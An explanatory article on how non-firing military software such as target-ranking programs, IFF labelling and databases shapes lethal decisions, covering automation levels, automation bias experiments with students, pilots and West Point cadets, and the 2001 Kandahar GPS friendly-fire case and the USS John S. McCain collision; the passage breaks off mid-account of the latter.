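# Decisions delegated to machines in military systems that do not fire on their own, and how they still kill

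## How military decisions are divided between people and machines

Armed forces use radar software to label aircraft as friendly or hostile, databases to store the positions of buildings, and ranking programs to sort people or sites into lists of possible targets. None of these systems fires a weapon. A soldier or officer keeps the formal authority to fire but acts on information from the systems, so a wrong label or position can kill people, just as a faulty weapon can. Investigators and researchers have looked for such errors in cases ranging from a false missile warning in the United States in 1979 to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

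*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows a fictional army watching a town in a neighbouring country. Software that scans satellite images has marked a disused community centre there because unmarked trucks keep coming and going. A mobile phone enters the area and sends a text message, and the words "launching soon" in the machine translation trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Telecoms records link the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man. A scoring program rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, looks at some of his social media posts, contacts and journeys, skips the remaining evidence and confirms. The system generates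 an intelligence report, and command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Image-recognition software labels the people below as military-aged males loading crates, and the analyst recommends an urgent strike before the trucks leave.

People approve decisions at several points in this story. But if the text message was about a shop that was about to open, the translation did most to settle Christo's fate, and nobody fired a weapon or approved anything at that step. Airwars invented the army and the man and chose the details to show how things go wrong, so the story is not evidence of how often they do. The group maintains that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

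*Kill chain* is the military term for the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine commonly divides it into six steps: find, fix (establish exactly where the target is), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage and assess. Airwars uses its own six steps: sensors and data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. Only one of the six steps in each scheme involves firing a weapon.

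*Decision authority* is the power, held formally or only in practice, to settle a question that others then act on. *Delegation* means handing a decision, or a step that largely settles it, to a machine. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers, sorts, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. A very simple example, from *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same numbers. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users may be unable to trace how an input led to an output. The paper also warns against the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the person's part in the decision, when sometimes it weakens it.

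A person can have formal authority over a decision that something else determines in practice, without anybody breaking a rule. A bank manager who signs every loan that a credit score clears, and refuses all the others, has formal authority over loans, but the score determines who gets one. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a military decision is the output of a process, so software that changes the process changes the decision, whoever makes it at the end. US Army planners, for example, mark out "decision points" before an operation and list the courses of action that go with them. If events meet certain criteria, the commander picks from that list. Software that assesses whether events have met the criteria therefore does a good part of the commander's work.

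Staff officers decided what reached the commander's desk long before computers existed. But a commander can ask a captain how he knows something, and the captain, unlike a machine, can be embarrassed by a weak answer. Automation also changes the work left to people. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) raised the same concern, that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for the result.

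### Levels and functions of automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out. The definition applies to single functions, and a job usually contains several, so one has to ask which functions the machine has taken over and how much of each.

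The best-known answer to "how much" comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out ten levels of automation. Later writers mostly use the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale in 2000. In paraphrase:

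| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | A veto within that time |
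| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Waiting for word |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

A single ladder of automation levels has no good place for a machine that does all the observing but makes no choices, and much military equipment works this way. In the same 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

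In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) placed THAAD, a fielded US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles, on this grid. It has relatively high automation in the first three functions and low in the fourth, because a person controls the launch. The other rows below are rough placements by the same method.

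| System | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar with tracking and labelling software | High | High | None | None |
| Target database | Low: people and other systems enter the records | Low: it stores and retrieves | None | None |
| Target-ranking program | High | High | Moderate: a ranked list, a shortlist or one candidate | None |
| THAAD battery | High | High | High | Low |
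| Air-defence battery in an automatic mode | High | High | High | High |

The grid measures how much of the work the machine does, which doesn't show how much harm a mistake can do. The target database is the least automated of the five and makes no judgments, but if it wrongly lists a building as a barracks, every later step may treat the building as one.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call the first two functions *information automation* and the last two *decision automation*. They say designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level, but they recommend a moderate level for choices that involve lethal force, unless the advice is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is. In the simulated battles they cite, wrong recommendations harmed people's choices much more than imperfect status information did. Their explanation is that a display of distances and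 positions shows the raw data, so the person still has to weigh the options, whereas someone who receives a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives.

That advice is sensible, but information is hard to separate from decisions in exactly the cases where people are killed. The label "hostile" describes an aircraft, but to a crew with orders to shoot at hostile aircraft, it also works as a recommendation to fire. In one of the experiments behind the advice, Crocoll and Coury (1990) counted a suggested identity for a target as decision automation.

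*Friend-or-foe identification (IFF)* shows how such a label comes about. IFF is radio equipment that prompts an aircraft to identify itself with a coded reply. An interrogator, usually mounted with the radar antenna, sends a pattern of pulses. A transponder on the aircraft receives the pattern and transmits a reply, which the equipment on the ground or ship matches to a radar track by direction and timing. Different patterns request different kinds of information, and operators call each kind of request a mode. An airliner replies with a four-digit code that air traffic control has assigned and, in another mode, with its altitude. Military aircraft have further modes, including encrypted ones that only a transponder with the current key can answer properly.

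A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because its transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong key. The equipment can therefore recognise friends, but people or software have to infer "foe" from the missing reply and the aircraft's speed, height, course and point of origin. If they mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the result can be *friendly fire*, an attack by a force on its own side or its allies.

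### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, level 5 on the scale, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, as at level 6, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. If a battery's whole crew fell asleep, it would still fire with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't describe what the person knows or how long they have to decide. The analyst in the Airwars story is in the loop, with three minutes and a machine translation. The same analyst would still be in the loop with a full day, a speaker of the dialect and someone who could look inside the trucks. A supervisor on the loop with twenty minutes and a separate radar picture may well have more control than an approver in the loop with ten seconds and one button.

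A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gives a figure of roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision in the US–Iran war earlier that year, based on the widely cited pace of a thousand strikes in 24 hours. That figure is a day divided by a thousand, so it assumes that one team makes all the decisions in a row. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each decision, and planners may have studied some of the targets months earlier. The calculation is still useful for any headquarters that claims to review every target, but it requires the number of strikes, the number of reviewers and the hours they worked. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't include any of this information.

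### What "non-lethal" means

The functions discussed here are non-lethal only in the sense that they do not themselves apply force. A label on a radar screen, for example, applies no force but can lead directly to a missile launch. Plenty of military software fits this description, including the decision support, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis systems that the International Committee of the Red Cross's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists alongside autonomous weapons. This use of "non-lethal" is unrelated to non-lethal weapons such as tear gas, which apply force to people but are intended not to kill.

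Air defence is hard to fit into the definition because a battery can use the same labelling software whether a person or the machine fires. In one mode, the battery's computer tracks an object, labels it as an incoming missile and displays the label to an operator, who presses the launch button. The labelling is then a non-lethal function, and the launch is a human act. In automatic mode, the battery launches at anything that meets preset criteria, so the crew has delegated the firing as well. This raises the questions that people ask about autonomous weapons, which in the United States come under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

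Analysts therefore have to classify individual functions rather than whole systems. If a battery in automatic mode shoots down a friendly aircraft because of a wrong label, the error began in identification, a function that applies no force. Separating identification from firing helps locate the fault, even though in this mode the label triggers the launch without a human decision. A crew that switches to manual fire but keeps the same bad labels removes the danger of automatic launch but not the danger of misidentification. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a crew was using automatic or manual fire, because that depends on the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) qualifies its findings for this reason.

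### How a wrong output gets past people

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, such as when an operator fires at a friendly aircraft because the screen shows it as hostile. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as when a watch officer never looks at an aircraft's raw radar return because the aircraft carries no warning. When a machine is right far more often than its crew, the crew will do worse by overruling it at every doubt. But people tend to rely more on machines that are more reliable, so they may be least alert to the rare failure of a very good one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the bias to the user's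 experience, the design of the interface and the rules of the organisation, and adds that stress and time pressure can make it worse. It concludes from cases in cars, airliners and air defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors.

*Error propagation* is the passage of a mistake from one step of a process to later steps, where it is treated as fact. In the Airwars story, a mistranslation would put false information into the file and also set off the emergency procedure that cuts the review to three minutes, weakening the check that might have caught the mistake. By the time command reads the intelligence report, the original message in dialect has become a finding about an active member of an enemy force. Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian case, in which faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement.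 The cases went through managers, prosecutors and courts, but these extra steps did not protect the accused because the same wrong figure passed from one to the next.

An *independent check*, a review that uses evidence other than what the machine or the shared record supplied, might have protected them. Armed forces already review whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, a procedure called *target vetting*, but this review is not always independent. If an officer only compares a target folder with the database it came from, the two will agree even if the database is wrong.

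Even a system that works as intended will produce *false positives*, cases that it wrongly flags as threats or targets. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are what the system says they are, and this can be low even when the system wrongly flags only a small share of civilians. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians. Its list then holds 900 fighters and 1,980 civilians, so its precision is 900 divided by 2,880, or 31 per cent. The same effect appears whenever the system is looking for something rare. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but misses more fighters, so a person who sets the cut-off at seven rather than eight makes a decision about many people at once.

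### The case for delegation

One real reason for armed forces to accept these risks is that phones, cameras, drones and satellites produce more material than analysts can review. Airwars, a critic of these systems, acknowledges that people cannot get through it at the speed militaries now demand. Without software, most of it would go unreviewed, including any evidence that a building was full of families. Nadibaidze and colleagues list possible humanitarian gains, along with speed and scale, among the arguments for decision support.

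An attack may also come too fast for a crew to carry out every step of the defence by hand. A missile that travels one kilometre a second and appears on radar 60 kilometres away arrives in a minute. In that minute, the crew has to notice it, identify it, decide whether to fire, and fire.

People also make mistakes, and they get tired, whereas software does not lose concentration after hours of watching an empty screen. In August 2021 US personnel followed a car through Kabul, mistook its driver for a terrorist, and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. People can misread a scene in this way without a ranking program. A machine should therefore be compared with the people who would otherwise do the job, working at the same hour and under the same pressure. In the simulations that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, people made better choices with correct machine advice, and the decision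 aids also made them faster.

These arguments for delegation are strongest when the attacker controls how much time there is to decide, as in air defence. An army that plans to strike a building can often wait, because the building will not move. A strike on a commander who is about to drive away falls somewhere in between. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written by advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, questions the claims that AI decision support will protect civilians and that a faster tempo is a benefit. The War on the Rocks commentary takes seriously the argument that a side which declines to speed up will lose to one that does, but calls it incomplete. A lawful strike may still wreck a ceasefire negotiation. In British practice, after the legal adviser has asked whether the force may lawfully strike, a policy adviser has to ask whether it should, and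 a ranking of targets by military value cannot answer that question.

Checking a machine's work also takes time. The machine saves time by doing a search that people would otherwise do, and an independent check means repeating part of that search. The commentary concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time it saved. It proposes that reviewers also use AI, to challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. That could help with faulty reasoning, but it would do little about a faulty record, since two programs that read the same wrong entry will probably reach the same conclusion.

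## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

Checking a machine's output is worth the time only if the reviewer catches enough of its mistakes without spoiling too many of its correct answers. Suppose a machine has to choose between two answers, such as "hostile" and "not hostile", and picks the wrong one with probability *e*. A reviewer accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and overturns a right one with probability *o*. Machine and reviewer together then err with probability

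*e·a* + (1 − *e*)·*o*

The first term is the share of machine mistakes that get through, and the second is the share of mistakes that the reviewer adds. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the reviewer overturns 5 per cent of its right answers and accepts 70 per cent of its wrong ones, the pair is wrong 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. If the reviewer accepts only 30 per cent of the wrong answers, the figure falls to 7.5 per cent. The pair matches the machine alone when the reviewer accepts 55 per cent of them, so this reviewer has to catch at least 45 per cent of the machine's mistakes to avoid raising the error rate.

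A very good machine is harder still to improve on. If it errs 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to almost 5 per cent even while catching every mistake. Good machines may still need review, though, because the formula counts all errors alike and they are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 buildings as targets, 100 of them wrongly. The reviewer who accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones stops 30 strikes on the wrong building and rejects 45 genuine targets. Total errors rise from 100 to 115, but the review is worth having if a strike on the wrong building is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target. For a ship's crew under missile attack, rejecting a correct warning may be the worse error, since it could sink the ship.

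Lyell and Coiera reviewed the older experiments in 2016 and found that people also tend to accept a larger share of a machine's wrong answers when the machine is consistently accurate. If an army halves its software's error rate but its reviewers become twice as likely to accept a wrong answer, as many mistakes get through as before.

### When the right answer is on the screen

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early measurement in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated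 aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six false prompts. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts, although the gauges or the map showed each time that the prompt was wrong, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid. On average, they guessed that it had announced 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

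Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the others, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it was right. The aid was wrong 12 times, and the students let through 6.36 of those mistakes on average, so *a* in the formula was about 0.53. They also got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong, which puts *o* at about 0.06, counting plain slips as well as deliberate rejections. Students erred 11.3 per cent of the time with the aid and 16.3 per cent without it, a reduction of almost a third. Obeying the aid every time would have given an error rate of 12 per cent, so their checking reduced errors only slightly.

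Airline pilots have also acted on a false warning in a simulator, though they may care more about a simulated gauge than students in a psychology laboratory do. Aviation Today (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers first reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message, then had the warning system announce a fire that did not exist. Almost all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

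Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that when airline pilots described how they had reached a decision in the simulator, they were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer who approved a bad target may therefore sincerely tell investigators that the other evidence supported it.

In the same period, engineers testing an early decision aid for retargeting the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missiles also found a potential for automation bias, and a higher level of automation did not always improve the controllers' performance.

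### When there is nothing left to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which the correct answer disappeared from view, unlike in Skitka's experiment, where it was always visible. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol that meant either enemy or civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they were not told that its responses were random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

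In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of the rounds where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online did so in 67.3 per cent. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. Participants' first answers were correct 72 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65 per cent online, but in rounds where the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 54 and 41 per cent. They changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often as their identifications.

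The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. Participants changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain device that gave its advice in a text box, and in 68 per cent with a humanoid that talked and gestured. Their own confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answers had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed them. People were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they gave some weight to the consequences of killing the wrong person.

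These poor results don't show people ignoring evidence. The symbol was gone, and nobody told the participants how well they or the robot were doing. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given that belief, it made sense to defer, but the belief was mistaken and rested on little more than the robot's introduction of itself as a fallible machine programmed to process imagery. So Holbrook and colleagues measured how much people trust an unfamiliar machine, whereas Skitka's team measured whether people look at what is in front of them. Military reviewers can be in either position. An analyst with the original drone footage can look again, but an officer who receives only a name, a score and a set of coordinates is much closer to Holbrook's participants.

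### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task closer to air defence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, but the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

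Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. The estimated rate rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background in the subject, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience, to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The differences are modest, though, and a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was correct. The average participant had also got only 2.65 of five practice identifications right, when guessing would average 2.5, and so had good reason to consider advice from a system that supposedly could do the task.

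Evidence from people in uniform is recent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. It compares them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture, the cadets switched their answers an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction between the two.

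It is hard to say why the cadets were more resistant. They were better at the task from the start, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they knew more about AI. They also took the survey three years later, when far more people had used AI tools. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin adjusted for practice scores and AI background and still found a gap. They think West Point's training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it, and the academy may instead admit people who are already careful.

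Neither survey gave participants time to get used to an adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command-and-control exercise with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After they recorded a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

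The dilemma has no correct answer, so the study measures influence, not error. It also had no control group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the nearly identical rates for robot and human advisers suggest that part of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary influence of a colleague's opinion. The nine-country survey weakly supports this, since its most persuasive adviser was a human analyst with extensive training.

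### Rejecting good advice

The opposite failure, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting software's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the software is more reliable. According to earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn cite, people become warier of a system once they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very dependable. In their own survey, participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Such self-confidence protects skilled operators from bad advice but also makes them more likely to reject good advice.

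Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But that percentage appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps an answer the AI has just confirmed has not rejected its advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible treatments were AI recommendations, so there were roughly 520 rounds with AI advice, including those where it matched the cadet's first answer. The percentage was calculated from 516 rounds, about the same number. The rates for following wrong advice are probably too low for a similar reason, since some of the wrong advice confirmed an answer that was already wrong, and in those rounds nobody could be misled into switching.

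Skitka's experiment is a better guide to the harm over-correction could do, because her aid was usually right. Her students responded wrongly to only about 6 per cent of its correct prompts, but there were 88 of those and only 12 incorrect ones. Per 100 events, they therefore made about five errors on prompts they should have followed and a little over six on mistakes they should have caught. Training that made reviewers more suspicious of all advice could easily cause as many errors on correct prompts as it prevented on incorrect ones.

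### What helps

Skitka's team tested the two simplest remedies, adding a second person and telling people to verify the machine's advice. In a second experiment, 144 students used the same simulator, alone or in pairs. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many false prompts as individuals did. The co-pilots had a stack of multiplication problems to do, standing in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so their attention was often elsewhere, as a second person's might be in a busy headquarters. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every prompt had no effect, and telling students in training that they must verify each one didn't help either. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six false prompts on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But this teaching didn't reduce the number of events they missed when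 the aid gave no prompt, perhaps because a prompt gives people a moment to recall the lesson.

Broader training in AI may be harder to get right. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 report on automation bias, recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. The nine-country survey supports thorough training, since people with the strongest background in AI followed its advice least readily. But a short introductory course might make things worse, because people who knew a little about AI were overconfident in it, while those who knew least were wary. The survey could not test this, since it compared different people and did not train anyone.

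Armies rely heavily on accountability, which they assign by having a named officer sign. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That may only mean that conscientious people both feel responsible and check things. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that requiring a signature will make a careless reviewer more careful.

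A popular proposal is to have people form a judgment before they see the machine's, and the experiments with the robot, the aircraft and the moral dilemma all worked this way. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and still gave way most of the time. None of these studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they show that the practice is not enough, but not how much it helps. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, the first answers were far more accurate than the final ones in the rounds where the robot disagreed, so an organisation that kept both and sent every disagreement to somebody else could have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They note that measures of this type reduced overtrust in a study about planning healthy meals, though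 that task is very different from military targeting.

People in the aircraft survey followed advice slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined tighter time limits with hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked, but this helped them little because the image no longer contained the answer. Press reports said some reviews in Gaza took 20 seconds, which would leave little time for checking, but a longer look at the same file would help only if the file contained something that could expose the error.

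Telling people that a machine is uncertain has had mixed results. General warnings did little for Skitka's students, who knew that their aid was fallible, or for Holbrook's participants, whose robot introduced itself as fallible. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, and people with little trust in AI barely responded to the description. The cadets responded more. But a reviewer can't tell from a label for the whole system which recommendations to doubt, and these experiments did not test a confidence figure for each recommendation. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, a review by Conti and Romeo (2025) favours designs that make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take too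 much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

Removing a faulty system may not undo its influence either. In one of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked on a classification task with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after the researchers removed it. They also extended the bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has learned what a target looks like from a program's output is therefore a poor independent check on that program, even when it is switched off.

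### Students, volunteers and military staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. Their later study with Samotin undermines the second claim. If cadets follow wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age, the percentages from public samples should not be applied to trained staff.

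The West Point cadets were also stand-ins, since none had served as an officer. They were about 22 years old and volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, in return for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points. Professional experience offers only limited protection, as the pilots with the imaginary engine fire showed. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from diagnostic software made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Another study by Mosier's group found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission.

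The experiments differ from military work in their conditions at least as much as in their participants. In the robot and aircraft experiments, the advice was no better than chance, and participants received it for a dozen rounds at most. A military reviewer may see hundreds of correct recommendations before the first bad one. The West Point experiment also could not test for errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to correct an answer when the adviser was silent.

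Staff in a headquarters also work under orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior commanders' decisions, not operator bias. They propose experiments on whole teams, and on sergeants and mid-career officers. Armed forces could also test their own reviewers by planting known errors in the recommendations that staff check during exercises, then counting how many errors the staff miss and how many good recommendations they reject.

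## A GPS receiver in Afghanistan and the steering of USS John S. McCain

In the experiments, people made mistakes by following bad advice. In two accidents that together killed eighteen people, the equipment gave no advice and worked as designed. A GPS receiver in Afghanistan displayed a correct position, but the man using it mistook that position, which was his own, for the target's. Near Singapore, the crew of a destroyer did not know which control station was steering the ship, though the ship was responding correctly to the station that had control.

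### The position sent to the bomber

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces and their Afghan allies were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. An Air Force combat controller, who directed aircraft to targets from the ground, called for a B-52 to bomb a Taliban outpost. The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb instead landed on a command post full of Americans and Afghans, killing three US soldiers and five Afghan fighters. Hamid Karzai, soon to become Afghanistan's interim leader, was at the post and survived.

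The usual explanation comes from Loeb (2002), whose Washington Post story *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* relies on one unnamed senior defence official. The controller was using a hand-held GPS receiver that soldiers called a "plugger". A GPS receiver measures only its own position, so the user normally enters the direction and distance to a target, and the receiver calculates the target's coordinates. The controller had done this a few minutes earlier for a Navy F/A-18 strike, which required coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds. The B-52 crew needed them in decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. Then the battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver restarted showing its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do. He did not know about this setting and sent the American position to the bomber as the target.

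The controller took the number from the receiver and passed it to the bomber crew, who entered it into the bomb. He had the best chance of catching the mistake, because he had just worked out the right answer, though the official did not explain what happened to the figure the controller had recorded. The change of format made it harder to compare the number with the one used in the earlier strike. A latitude of 31° 45′ 36″, for example, is 31 + 45/60 + 36/3600 = 31.76 degrees. Because the same place looks different in the two formats, a wrong number in the new one would not stand out. It would also be close to the right number, since the latitude or longitude of a target two kilometres away differs from the observer's own by only about 0.02 of a degree.

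The bomber crew could have caught the error only by comparing the target with the position of the American command post, if they had that position. Reading the coordinates back to the controller, a common safeguard against mishearing, would not have exposed the error, because the controller would have checked them against the same wrong number. The bomb steered to the coordinates it received and could not detect who was there.

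The defence official called it "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and said that the Air Force and Army had a serious training problem. Training would help, but every user has to receive it and then remember it under fire. The default made sense when soldiers mostly used the receiver to find out where they were, but it became dangerous when they used the receiver to aim bombs. A receiver that came back on with a blank screen, or made the user choose which position to show, would have added a few seconds. A simple automatic check could also have shown that the target and the sender were in the same place.

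The story of the battery is detailed and plausible, but its public basis is still one official's word. US Central Command, which ran the war, declined to comment to Loeb because its investigation was under review, and Lawrence Journal-World (2002) reported five days later that the review was still open. Later versions add little support. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) summarizes the Post story. In Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, the restarted receiver transmits the aim point directly to the bomber, which leaves out the man who read the number and passed it on.

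### How the McCain's crew lost track of the steering

The equipment on USS John S. McCain was far more elaborate than a GPS receiver. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking the oil tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait when it turned left across the tanker's path. The tanker's bow tore a 28-foot-wide hole in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that flooded in under a minute, and 48 others were injured.

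A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, made by Northrop Grumman. It had touch screens for steering and speed, linked to radar and digital maps, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica. The Navy wanted the system partly because it would let as few as three sailors on the bridge navigate a destroyer. Several stations could steer the ship or control its propellers. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side on the bridge, and another was at the stern. A software setting determined which station was in control.

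At 05:19 the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor to take over the speed from the lee helm. During the change, steering control also moved to the lee helm without anyone noticing.

In its normal, computer-assisted mode, the system would have required a sailor at each station to press a button before steering moved from one to the other. Sanchez had put it in backup manual mode, which let a sailor at one station take the steering without anyone at the other agreeing. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over if an attack destroyed the bridge.

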